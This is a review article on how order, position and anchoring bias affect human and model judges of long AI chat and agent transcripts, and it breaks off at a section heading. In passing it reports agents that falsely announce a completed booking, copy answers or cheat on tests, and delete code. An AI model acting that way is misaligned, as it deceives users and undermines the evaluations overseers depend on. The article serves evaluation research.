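# Order and anchoring effects when humans and AI models judge long AI transcripts

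## How long AI transcripts are judged and where order can enter

An order effect is a change in a verdict caused only by the order in which a judge sees the same material. An anchoring effect is a shift in a verdict toward a number, label or opinion that the judge saw beforehand. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. Both now matter to AI developers too, who rely on people and language models to read long records of what an AI system did and judge whether it did well.

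### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the full record of an AI conversation or agent run. A chat transcript contains the user's messages and the model's replies. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through software tools. Its transcript is longer because it also includes every tool call, such as a request to look up an order or run code, and whatever the tool returned. Researchers also use "trace", "trajectory" or "log" to mean roughly the same thing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, a booking agent can announce a reservation at the end of its transcript when no such reservation exists in the airline's database.

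A turn is one user message and its reply or, in an agent run, one step. Published counts are not always comparable, because some research groups count turns differently. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, count a user message and the assistant's answer as one turn. In the customer-service benchmark *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent either sends a message or calls a tool in each turn, but not both.

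Real support chats are mostly short. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the median conversation in a sample of 4,000 from live service had three user turns, and about a quarter had only one. Test conversations are longer. The support scenarios in *ReIn* (2026) averaged between 11 and 20 turns, depending on the kind of request. Agent runs have no natural limit on length, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops ranging from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one very long run, in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and together they generated 13 million tokens, the words and word-pieces that models read and write. People don't read a record that long the way they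 read a chat, so a finding about ten-turn conversations may not hold for it.

### Why people and models judge them

Much of this judging is used to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people, called preference annotators, which of two or more AI outputs is better. They collect many such choices and tune a model towards the outputs that annotators prefer. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the winner. That list doesn't include which response the annotator read first, so anyone who later suspects an order effect may be unable to test for it.

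Models also supply preference labels. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well reward models (models that predict preferences) can tell good agent runs from bad. Three language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. Another model then compared the two runs in each pair directly, and the researchers kept only the pairs where its choice matched the scores.

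Developers also use transcripts to rank systems against each other. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied which ride-hailing agents waste the customer's time. Annotators read two complete, successful transcripts of the same task and picked the more efficient one, without seeing which model had produced each. The researchers used 320 such votes to set the penalties in a score that they applied to 24 models.

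People also judge transcripts for safety evaluation and debugging, where a pass or fail mark leaves out too much. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. An agent that passes may have copied the answer from the project's history. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that its staff use AI-assisted transcript review to find and fix cases of cheating in their own tests. Sometimes the test is at fault. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected more decimals. The model scored 95% after those problems were fixed and the set-up around it was made less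 restrictive.

This reading is slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators took about 20 minutes per support transcript just to check faults that a model had already marked. This is why people use model judges, which are language models prompted or trained to score, compare or find faults in AI outputs. Research papers usually use the term "LLM-as-a-judge".

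### Scoring, comparing and finding faults

For example, a reviewer at an online shop might have a queue of 40 transcripts from the AI support agent that handles returns. Thirty-nine are sound or have minor flaws. In the other, the agent pays a refund without first checking that the order qualifies.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted this fault in simulated support runs. The correct procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, pay, and then reply. The faulty run skips the eligibility check. The payment still goes through because the payment tool does not enforce the rule, and the closing message is identical to the one in a correct run. Only a judge who looks at the steps can catch the error. At 20 minutes a transcript, finding one such error takes more than 13 hours of reading.

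The reviewer could score or label each transcript by itself, which is called single-item scoring or "pointwise" judging. The label may be a yes or no, a category, a count, or a place on a scale such as 0 to 5. This method requires few verdicts (40 for 40 transcripts), but she has to hold the same standard from the first transcript to the last, which people find hard. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological evidence that people are less reliable at placing an item on an absolute scale than at telling two items apart.

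That is the argument for pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two transcripts and picks the better one. The answer is often graded, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a five-point scale between response A and response B as a typical format. Comparison also has drawbacks. Forty transcripts make 780 possible pairs, and it is odd to ask which of two transcripts is better when the customers had different problems. A study can also combine comparison with separate scoring. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) had people choose between two agent transcripts while model judges scored each one separately, then checked whether the higher score went to the transcript constructed to be better.

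In fault-finding, the judge identifies what went wrong in the transcript and where. This is the most natural format for the reviewer, since she needs to find the missing eligibility check, not rank transcripts. Pisupati and colleagues had model judges decide whether each step of a run contained an error, with a short written critique. Tang and colleagues combined fault-finding with comparison. Their judges see two conversations, one with a single planted flaw, and must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A judge scores zero unless all three answers are right.

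Judges can apply any of the formats to single turns or to the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues tried both and found that neither was clearly better. Judging turn by turn keeps attention on small differences, but a conversation can be worse than its turns are individually, for instance when the assistant keeps repeating itself.

### How a model judge works in practice

A model judge works from a prompt with four parts: instructions, a rubric that defines what counts as good or bad, the transcript, and a description of the verdict to return. The prompt can be very short. One in *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains the agent's task, the agent's run, five guidelines (including be impartial, look for errors and explain the reasoning), and a request for an analysis followed by a verdict of TRUE or FALSE.

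The prompt in *Counsel* is more detailed. It first lists four kinds of error: wrong information to the user, faulty reasoning, misuse of a tool, and a missed step in the workflow. The shop's unchecked refund would count as a missed step. The prompt then gives the agent's available tools, the conversation so far, and the step under review.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects practical advice on prompting model judges from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and others. It recommends telling the judge explicitly that its job is to grade, because a model judge sometimes continues the agent's task instead. It also recommends defining every level of the scale, not just the two ends, and asking for an explanation that cites supporting passages before the grade. For long transcripts, it suggests splitting the text into pieces.

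Cutting a transcript can remove evidence the judge needs. Dubois and colleagues kept the transcripts whole in their worked example, a judge that detects refusals, because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. A judge that stopped at the first refusal would have misclassified those runs.

### Four places where order or an earlier value can act

The order of turns within a single transcript can affect how it is judged. The unchecked refund might come at turn 4, followed by a dozen courteous and competent turns, or at turn 16, just before the goodbye. Primacy means giving extra weight to what came first, and recency means giving extra weight to what came last. Smith and colleagues note that in the psychological literature recency is more prominent when people judge immediately, while the latest material is still fresh. A reviewer who scores each transcript as she finishes it is judging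 immediately in this sense. A model judge has the whole text in its prompt and does not need to remember turn 4 as a person would, but a passage's position in a long prompt can still affect the verdict.

In a pairwise comparison, one transcript has to be A and the other B. Position bias is the tendency to favour the first or second slot regardless of which transcript is in it. If the reviewer leans towards A, the run with the unchecked refund will be judged more favourably as A than as B, even though its text is the same. Tang and colleagues take the common precaution of shuffling which conversation goes in which slot. This stops the bias from helping the same side every time, but any single verdict can still be biased.

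Order can also enter through the queue, when earlier transcripts or verdicts influence the current judgment. This is called carry-over, and contrast and assimilation are two kinds. Contrast pushes a judgment away from the previous item. If the faulty transcript is number 23, and number 22 had a rude agent and a lost order, number 23 may look acceptable beside it. With assimilation, the judgment drifts towards what came before, so number 23 may pass because it follows a run of easy passes. Smith and colleagues raise the problem of carry-over for dialogue ratings, where the first model an annotator sees can affect how they use the scale from then on.

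The way the operator runs a model judge determines whether carry-over can occur. With a fresh context, meaning a new session for each transcript, nothing from number 22 is present when the model judges number 23. A human reviewer cannot start fresh in this way. If the operator instead feeds all 40 transcripts into one session, the prompt includes the earlier transcripts and the verdicts on them. The same choice arises within a transcript when the judge rules step by step. Pisupati and colleagues showed their judges the agent's earlier steps but withheld the judges' own earlier verdicts.

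Last, a transcript may contain an anchor, which is a score, label or opinion that a judge sees before judging and that pulls the verdict towards it. The log of an agent run often includes the pass or fail mark from an automatic grader. If number 23 carries a "pass" because the customer got the right amount of money, the reviewer starts from "pass". Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters blind to the model judge's output for this kind of reason. But they also list earlier scores as useful context for a model judge's prompt. That may well be right when the judge is explaining a failure, but it is riskier when the judge is giving an independent grade.

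In *Counsel*, the annotators saw the model judge's output on screen beside the transcript, because their task was to say whether that output was correct. They might have agreed with the judge less if they had looked for the errors without seeing its output.

The format determines which of these influences can occur. Single-item scoring has no A and B, so this kind of position bias cannot arise, but it depends on a steady scale, which carry-over disturbs. Dubois and colleagues consider the positional biases of pairwise comparison difficult to control and the calibration problems of single-item scoring easier to fix. A reviewer who compares pairs one after another, with earlier scores on display, is open to all four influences.

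Studies usually report the size of such an effect in percentage points or as Cohen's d. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If reviewers catch the unchecked refund 60% of the time when it comes early in the queue and 50% when it comes late, the gap is 10 percentage points. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If the standard deviation is two points, a one-point shift gives a d of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

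## When dependence on order is an error, and how it is measured

Order dependence is an error only when a judge's verdict changes under a reordering that leaves the relevant facts unchanged. Some reorderings do change those facts, and then the verdict should change too. Suppose a support agent tells a customer that refunds take 30 days, then corrects this to five days. If the same two messages came in the opposite order, the customer would leave with the wrong answer, so a judge should score the two conversations differently.

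### Which reorderings leave the facts alone

Swapping two independent transcripts meets the condition, because whoever set up the comparison chose their order, and that choice carries no information about either run. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, argue that reversing a pair of news summaries cannot change which is better, so a verdict that changes is wrong in at least one of the two orders. This argument needs no answer key, which most transcripts don't have. It also applies to pairs of equal quality, since "A is better" and "B is better" are then both false. However, the test doesn't show which verdict was wrong, and a bad judge can still pass it, for example by always picking the longer transcript.

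When someone judges several transcripts, dependence on their order is an error only if the transcripts are independent. If the second transcript records the same customer calling back, and only its position on the page shows that it came later, the order is information about the case.

Shuffling a queue also meets the condition, because the shop reviewer's transcript number 23 contains the same words whether she reads it 23rd or third. The norm still applies if she learns as she goes. If she discovers at number 30 that sale items are never refundable, and judges better from then on, the error is in her earlier verdicts, which she should go back and fix. The exception is an instruction that depends on the queue's order, such as "flag anything worse than what you have seen so far".

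Shuffling the turns of one transcript usually changes what is being judged as well as its order. If the payment is moved before the eligibility check, a correct run becomes a faulty one. Even when no procedure is involved, replies refer back to earlier messages, so a shuffled chat may stop making sense. An experimenter who shuffles turns therefore can't attribute a different score to position.

To study position within a transcript, the experimenter has to move a flaw that does the same harm wherever it appears and that no other turn mentions, corrects or builds on. For example, if the customer asks in passing about Sunday opening hours and the agent gets them wrong, that exchange can sit at turn 4 or turn 16 while every other word stays the same. The unchecked refund can move only together with the request, the order lookup and the payment, and only if nothing else in the chat depends on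 the money. Coding runs are harder still, because an early mistake often spoils the work that follows, which is a good reason for a lower mark.

### Counting flips

A swap test shows a judge the same pair of transcripts in both orders. The experimenter has to record which transcript won, not which position, because a judge that answers "the first one" both times has picked a different transcript each time. From here on, A and B each refer to the same transcript in either order.

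The flip rate, in the form that Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, give it, is

flip rate = pairs whose winner changes ÷ all pairs judged in both orders.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measure position consistency, the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in both orders, rather than the share in which the winner changes. For lists of three or more candidates, they rotate the list until each candidate has been in each position once, and count the list as consistent only if the same candidate wins every time.

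Neither number shows which slot benefits. For that Shi and colleagues define preference fairness. Let f be the number of pairs where the judge picked the first slot both times, and s the number where it picked the second slot both times. Their raw score weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

raw score = s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f).

Preference fairness rescales the raw score between its lowest and highest achievable values, so that −1 means the judge always picks the first slot, +1 means it always picks the second, and 0 means it favors neither. The raw score simplifies to s − f, so if the extremes are plus and minus the number of pairs n, preference fairness is (s − f)/n.

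If a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, is consistent on 70, picks the first slot both times on 24 and picks the second slot both times on 6, its flip rate is 30%, its position consistency is 0.70 and its preference fairness is −0.18. If the 30 flips were split evenly between the slots, preference fairness would be 0, the ideal score, but the flip rate would still be 30%. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model compared short statements for political science studies. Its flip rates in two studies were nearly the same, 8.8% and 8.5%, but it tended to favour the second statement in one and showed almost no preference for either position in the other.

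Audits sometimes report only how often the first slot wins, which in the example is a mild-sounding 59%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proved for multiple-choice questions that this kind of unevenness exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by the lean among the items that flip. Here the flip rate is 0.30 and the first slot takes 80% of the flips, 0.30 above an even split, so its overall win rate is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 above one half. A judge that flips on only 18 pairs, always towards the first slot, would also give the first slot 59% of the wins.

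### Ties

If the judge may answer "equal", two orders can produce four outcomes. Zarei and colleagues count them separately: C pairs have the same winner twice, B pairs reverse outright, U pairs are "equal" in one order only, and T pairs are "equal" in both. Out of N pairs,

- strict reversal rate = B/N
- total order disagreement = (B + U)/N
- order consistency = (C + T)/N
- winner coverage = C/N.

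The choice among these measures can change the conclusion. Zarei and colleagues found that when GPT-5-mini had to pick a winner, it reversed its verdict on 27.1% of pairs. Adding an "equal" option cut strict reversals to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs the judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. Coverage matters as well, because a judge that answers "equal" to every pair is perfectly consistent but useless.

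Whether a tie is a good answer depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as the right verdict when two answers differ only in presentation, and as lost resolution when one is moderately better supported. Some researchers convert every flip into a tie afterward. This gives them a usable label for each pair, but readers can no longer tell whether the judge found no difference or chose by position.

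### A model with an order term

Counts treat a flip on a near-tie and a flip on a lopsided pair alike. A simple statistical model separates quality from order:

logit P(A wins) = d + b·o.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The quality gap d is positive if the judge rates A higher, and o is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The order term b is positive for a judge that favours the first slot. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate b for each model judge and traces the idea to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

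In this example, b is 1. If the transcripts are equally good (d = 0), A wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. If A is slightly better (d = 0.5), the figures are 82% and 38%, so A usually loses when it comes second, even though it is better. If A is much better (d = 3), they are 98% and 88%. Order changes which transcript is more likely to win only when the absolute value of b is larger than that of d.

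Some judges return a probability instead of a winner. *Who can we trust?* (2026) says that for these judges, the probability that A wins when A is in the first slot and the probability that B wins when B is in the first slot should add up to 1. In the slightly-better case they add up to 0.82 + 0.62 = 1.44, and the extra 0.44 is the lean towards the first slot.

If A always comes first, the data give only d + b, so the quality gap d can't be separated from the order bias b. Judging the same pair in both orders separates them. A cycle of single judgments also works, which is useful for old datasets that recorded the order but never swapped it. For example, if A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three logits cancels the quality gaps and leaves 3b. Cai and colleagues work out the general condition.

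*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving b out also makes a judge with a strong lean toward one slot look less sensitive to quality than it is, even if every pair appears equally often in both orders. Let D be the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share in which it picks the second. When two answers are close in quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity is about 1 − D² times its true sensitivity. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so it seems only about 36% as sensitive as it is.

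The model assumes that b is the same for every pair a judge sees. The JEV result is a reason to doubt that, and Shaik and colleagues point out that a flip alone isn't enough to tell whether the judge generally prefers one slot or the effect is specific to that comparison.

### Why swaps need same-order repeats

A model judge can change its verdict even when the input is the same. How often this happens depends largely on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Near 0, the model picks the most likely word each time, and at 1 it samples more freely. Any flip rate therefore includes some changes caused by this randomness rather than by order.

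Suppose two judges each change their verdict on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped. When asked the same question twice in the same order, one changes its verdict 10% of the time and the other 30%. Swapping the order therefore triples the first judge's rate of changed verdicts but has no measurable effect on the second's. The swap test alone would show the same position bias for both.

The gap between the two rates measures how much order changes A's chance of winning. Suppose A wins with probability p from the first slot and q from the second, and separate calls are independent. Two calls in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two calls in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) if A is first and 2q(1 − q) if A is second. Subtracting the average of these two same-order probabilities from the opposite-order probability leaves (p − q)². The steady judge's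 gap is 0.20, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 45 percentage points in A's chance of winning. The erratic judge's gap is zero, so order does not change A's chance of winning.

Small order effects barely change flip rates because the shift in probability is squared. Moving A's chance of winning from 45% to 55% adds one percentage point of disagreement. But if the effect favors the first slot by that much on every pair, the first slot wins 55% of all verdicts, and counting its wins reveals the effect with far fewer verdicts.

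Shi and colleagues measure noise with repetition stability. They put the same prompt to the judge several times and compute

repetition stability = average over prompts of (count of the commonest answer ÷ number of repeats).

The stability score comes from three repeats at temperature 1 and can't be compared directly with a flip rate. A prompt whose answers split two to one scores 0.67, but two of its three possible pairs of answers disagree. With three repeats and two possible answers, a stability of 0.95 therefore means that two calls on the same prompt disagree about 10% of the time.

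In published tests that repeated identical calls, all on short texts, swapping the order changed some judges' verdicts far more often than repetition did, and others' only somewhat more often. Shaik and colleagues ran four small open models with randomness turned off. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping changed between 19 and 47. In the news-summary study, identical calls to DeepSeek-V3.1 disagreed on about 4% of verdicts, and swaps reversed about 32%. For GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before answering, the figures were about 15% and 21 to 26%, so noise could account for much of what looks like position bias. Ok and colleagues asked three closed GPT models multiple-choice questions. For two of them, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question, and for the third, somewhat more often. Those models were answering questions,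 not judging, but the same control applies.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeats. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges at temperature zero on a commercial cloud service, and between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts still flipped on identical re-runs, depending on the judge.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a "flip rate" that mixes noise with any effect of order. Two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of short answers, 50 times each, at temperature 1. The flip rate is one minus the majority's share of the 50 verdicts, and it averaged 13.6%. The paper presents this as instability under identical conditions, but the order of the two answers was random in each trial.

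How much this matters depends on whether verdicts are recorded by answer or by slot. If a judge with no randomness always picks the first slot, its 50 verdicts split roughly in half when recorded by answer, so it looks random, but it looks perfectly consistent when they are recorded by slot. The paper uses the letter A both for the answer in the first slot and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so it is hard to tell which method its figures use. At temperature zero the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to the way the service runs the models, but if those trials also mixed the orders, position could produce some of it. A log of the order in each trial would settle this without any new calls, because verdicts could be compared within each order and then across orders.

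This control can't be used in the same form with human judges, because a person who sees a pair again may remember their first answer. The usual substitute is to randomly assign half the people to each order. The difference in A's win rate between the two groups estimates p − q directly, and ordinary inconsistency averages out within each group. This design can't show which individuals would have chosen differently in the other order.

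### Does order break ties or override preferences?

If repeats have ruled out noise and the judge still flips when the order is swapped, the flip may reflect either tie-breaking or distortion. In tie-breaking, the milder case, the judge had no preference and defaulted to one slot. In distortion, the judge did prefer one transcript, but the order overrode that preference. In the model's terms, d is zero in tie-breaking, while in distortion it is real but smaller than b.

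The evidence that judges use position to break ties is that their verdicts flip more often when the options are close. Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the quality gap grew, and Ok and colleagues found that models changed their answers mostly on questions where their top two options had similar probabilities. Zarei and colleagues call position a "low-signal fallback", but their evidence is indirect, since the pairs that flipped were barely more alike in wording or structure than the pairs that didn't. Zarei and colleagues argue that all their summaries were so similar that the judges had little else to go on.

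However, flips on close pairs could come from either indifference or distortion, because small preferences are the easiest to override. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) proposes a test to distinguish the two. The model judges a pair in both orders at temperature 0, then many times at temperature 1, with each order used equally often. If the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and keeps a majority at temperature 1, the preference is robust. If the slot decides at temperature 0 but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1, the preference is fragile, meaning that it exists but order hid it at temperature 0. If the options instead split evenly at temperature 1, the model is indifferent.

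Their worked example shows why randomness helps. A model values option X at 5.0 and option Y at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, the first option always wins, which hides the preference for Y. If the first option's value also gets noise drawn uniformly from −0.4 to +0.4, X wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, compared with 87.5% for Y. Averaged over both orders, Y wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

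Yin and colleagues tried this on three small models choosing paint colours for a child's room, with four quality levels per model. At temperature 0, position determined at least 98% of the choices in all twelve cases. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference between the colours. So order sometimes overrides a preference, at least in these models. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently.

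With enough repeats, the test will detect some hidden preference in almost any pair, perhaps 51 to 49, and calling that a distortion overstates it. The size of the preference matters more than its existence. The test also needs many fresh calls, so it can't be used on people.

Small gaps between the separate scores of two answers are poor evidence that pairwise winners are often spurious, although Yagubyan reads them that way. The scale can simply be too coarse to show a real difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs to which GPT-5 had given identical scores although a reference showed one answer to be better. When asked to compare the two answers directly, GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of cases and reached 78.5% accuracy.

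What a judge prefers can also differ from what is better. A judge that can't see that the eligibility check is missing may be indifferent between a sound run and a faulty one. If it then lets the slot decide, it is only breaking a tie by its own preferences, but the shop gets a wrong verdict whenever the slot favours the faulty run. An experimenter can detect this error with a pair of transcripts that differ only in a planted flaw, because the better one should win from either slot. Choices between paint colours can't reveal it, since no colour is correct.

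## Early and late turns: how people weigh them

The shop reviewer should give a transcript the same score whether the wrong opening hours come at turn 4 or turn 16. Psychologists have tested whether people weigh early and late evidence equally, mostly using short lists of evidence rather than transcripts. In some experiments early evidence counted more (primacy), and in others late evidence did (recency). According to the best-known theory, much of this difference depends on when the experimenter asks for the verdict.

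### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, treat a judgment as a running opinion that each new item pushes up or down:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R].

Here S_k is the opinion after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(x_k) is how good or bad the new item looks by itself, from −1 to +1. R is the reference point the person compares the item with, and w_k is the weight the item gets. When the question is whether a claim is true, such as "this agent served the customer well", R is 0, so good items raise the opinion and bad items lower it.

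An item's weight depends on the person's current opinion, S_(k−1). For a bad item, the weight is the person's sensitivity times S_(k−1), and for a good item it is the sensitivity times 1 − S_(k−1). The higher the opinion, the more a bad item lowers it and the less a good item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. For example, a rude reply lowers a reviewer's opinion of an agent more if that opinion was high.

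Suppose the reviewer starts at 0.5, has a sensitivity of 0.5, and reads one good turn (+0.6) and one bad turn (−0.6).

| Order | After the first turn | After the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.455 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.545 |

The later turn has more influence in both orders. A good turn of this strength moves the opinion 0.3 of the way to 1, and a bad one lowers it by 0.3 of its current value. The gap between the two orders is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, whatever the starting opinion, and stronger items produce a larger gap. Two good turns produce no order effect, because each closes its own fraction of the remaining distance and the result is the same in either order.

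In a long transcript the effect can be much larger. In an invented example with the same start and sensitivity, 15 of 16 turns are mildly good (+0.2) and one gives the wrong opening hours (−0.6). The reviewer ends at 0.84 if the mistake comes at turn 4, and at 0.63 if it comes at turn 16. The 15 good turns alone would have taken her to 0.90, so the late mistake lowers her final score about five times as much as the early one. Each good turn after the mistake removes a tenth of the remaining loss, and the same mechanism operates with other inputs.

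All this assumes that R is 0. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, note that another version of the model, in which the person compares each item with her current opinion, is better suited to estimating a quantity, such as a score from 1 to 5. If she always moves 30% of the way towards the latest turn, that turn supplies 30% of the final score, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%. Order then matters even when every turn is good. If she instead moves 1/k of the way at turn k, all turns count equally. A reviewer might therefore show different order effects when scoring service quality and when deciding whether the agent broke a rule.

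### Judging along the way or once at the end

The model's central prediction is that the order effect depends on when people give their verdict. If they state an opinion after every item, conflicting evidence should produce recency, as in the table. If they judge once, at the end of a short and simple series, they can start from the first item and make a single adjustment for the rest. Combined this way, the later items each count for less than they would alone, which can produce primacy.

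Hogarth and Einhorn expected that when items are too complex to hold in mind together, people would update their judgment as they read, which gives later items more weight (recency). They also expected a long series to push judgments towards primacy, because people tire and respond less to each new item. An agent transcript is both complex and long, so the theory doesn't clearly predict which effect will be stronger when a reviewer reads the whole transcript before scoring it.

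The prediction that people who judge step by step give more weight to recent evidence has held up fairly well. Barnett and colleagues ran a game in which two contestants each showed the participant one stick from a hidden set. One contestant wanted the participant to think the sticks were long on average, and the other wanted the opposite. Participants moved a slider after each stick. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence for opposite sides, a case nearly identical to the worked example, participants gave more weight to the second.

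*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also reports a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and a larger one when the items were further apart in value, as the multiplication above implies. The effect persisted after training meant to help people understand the task, so a paragraph in the reviewer's instructions may not fix the problem.

The prediction for a single verdict at the end has matched the results less well. Auditors are a useful comparison because they too read through a body of evidence and then give a professional opinion. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reports two experiments with mixed evidence. Order affected auditors' step-by-step judgments in both experiments, but it affected a single judgment at the end in only one. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington, 2005)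 reviewed the accounting studies that had used the model and described some of their results as mixed.

Length hasn't reliably produced primacy either. Pinsker (2011) gave students and amateur investors long series of company news and found recency in every condition, including when the news arrived all at once. In the experiments with 40 items, recency was stronger when the items came one at a time. Pinsker suggests that investors who actively look for information may not lose attention the way the model assumes. A reviewer on her thirtieth support transcript of the day may be less alert than Pinsker's participants, so these results don't rule out an effect of fatigue.

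A rival theory predicts nearly the reverse. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe Hastie and Park's 1986 distinction between judgments people form as information arrives, which tend towards primacy, and judgments they reconstruct from memory, which tend towards recency. The two theories may be about different things. Someone who must report a new opinion after each item has to attend to that item, while someone who forms an impression silently can let the first few items influence how they interpret the rest. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, suspect that differences in how researchers collected the verdicts explain some of the conflicting results on legal evidence.

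The wording of the question can matter too. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) reviews experiments in which people learn from a series of cases whether one thing causes another. Some experiments found primacy and others recency, and the effects were usually subtle. In one, participants roughly averaged all the cases when asked how strong the cause was, but relied more on recent ones when asked to predict what would happen next. People may therefore rely on different parts of the same transcript when asked "How well did the agent handle this conversation?" and when asked "Would you trust it with the next customer?" Other experiments in the review found that loading people's working memory pushed them towards recency, and a transcript full of tool calls loads it heavily.

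### Does everyone do it?

Average effects can misrepresent individual reviewers. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants guess which of two hidden states was true. They saw four signals, each correct with a known probability such as 60%, and reported their belief after each. Some sequences contained three signals for one state and one for the other. With 60% signals and even starting odds, the correct final belief in the majority state is 69%, no matter when the opposing signal appears.

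Most participants showed almost no order effect. Between a quarter and a third showed a large one: their belief was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the odd signal came last, often low enough to favour the wrong state. When the odd signal came earlier, its exact position made essentially no difference. If a third of reviewers shift by 40 points and the others don't shift at all, the average shift is about 13 points, although no reviewer shifts by that amount.

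This pattern differs from the gradual fading in the 16-turn example. If it carries over to transcripts, the risk is concentrated in the last turn, and a polite goodbye after the mistake might remove that risk. But drawing balls from urns is very different from a support chat, and the study used only four signals, far fewer than 16 turns.

Sarnoff's results also count against Hogarth and Einhorn's equation, in which a person's new opinion depends only on their current opinion and the next item. Sarnoff compared how the same person responded to the same signal from the same starting belief, once after they had built up that belief from earlier signals and once after the experimenter had stated it. The answers differed by as much as 15 points, even among people who showed no order effect. Participants seem to have kept track of the whole set of signals. A reviewer who remembers that a transcript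 had one mistake and fifteen good turns has more information than a single running score contains.

People can also react too little to new evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI system and report how accurate they thought it was. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate that probability theory requires. Revising this slowly makes a first impression last longer. The researchers didn't reverse the order of the system's successes and failures, so it's unclear from this experiment whether early ones counted for more.

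### The peak-end rule

The peak-end rule is often cited as a reason endings matter. Under this rule, people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for 30 more as the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern among patients who reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings of the whole procedure tracked the average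 of the worst moment and the last few minutes, and had almost no relation to its length.

Both experiments concern people remembering their own feelings, so the rule is relevant to the customer who rates a support chat after going through it. It predicts that a few friendly closing turns will improve the rating of a chat that solved nothing. The shop reviewer isn't recalling her own experience, and she can scroll back to turn 4. She may still give the ending extra weight because she read it last, but that is ordinary recency and needs separate evidence. She may also be right to react strongly to the worst moment, since one unchecked refund can matter more than how polite the rest of the chat was.

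### Ratings of turns and ratings of whole conversations
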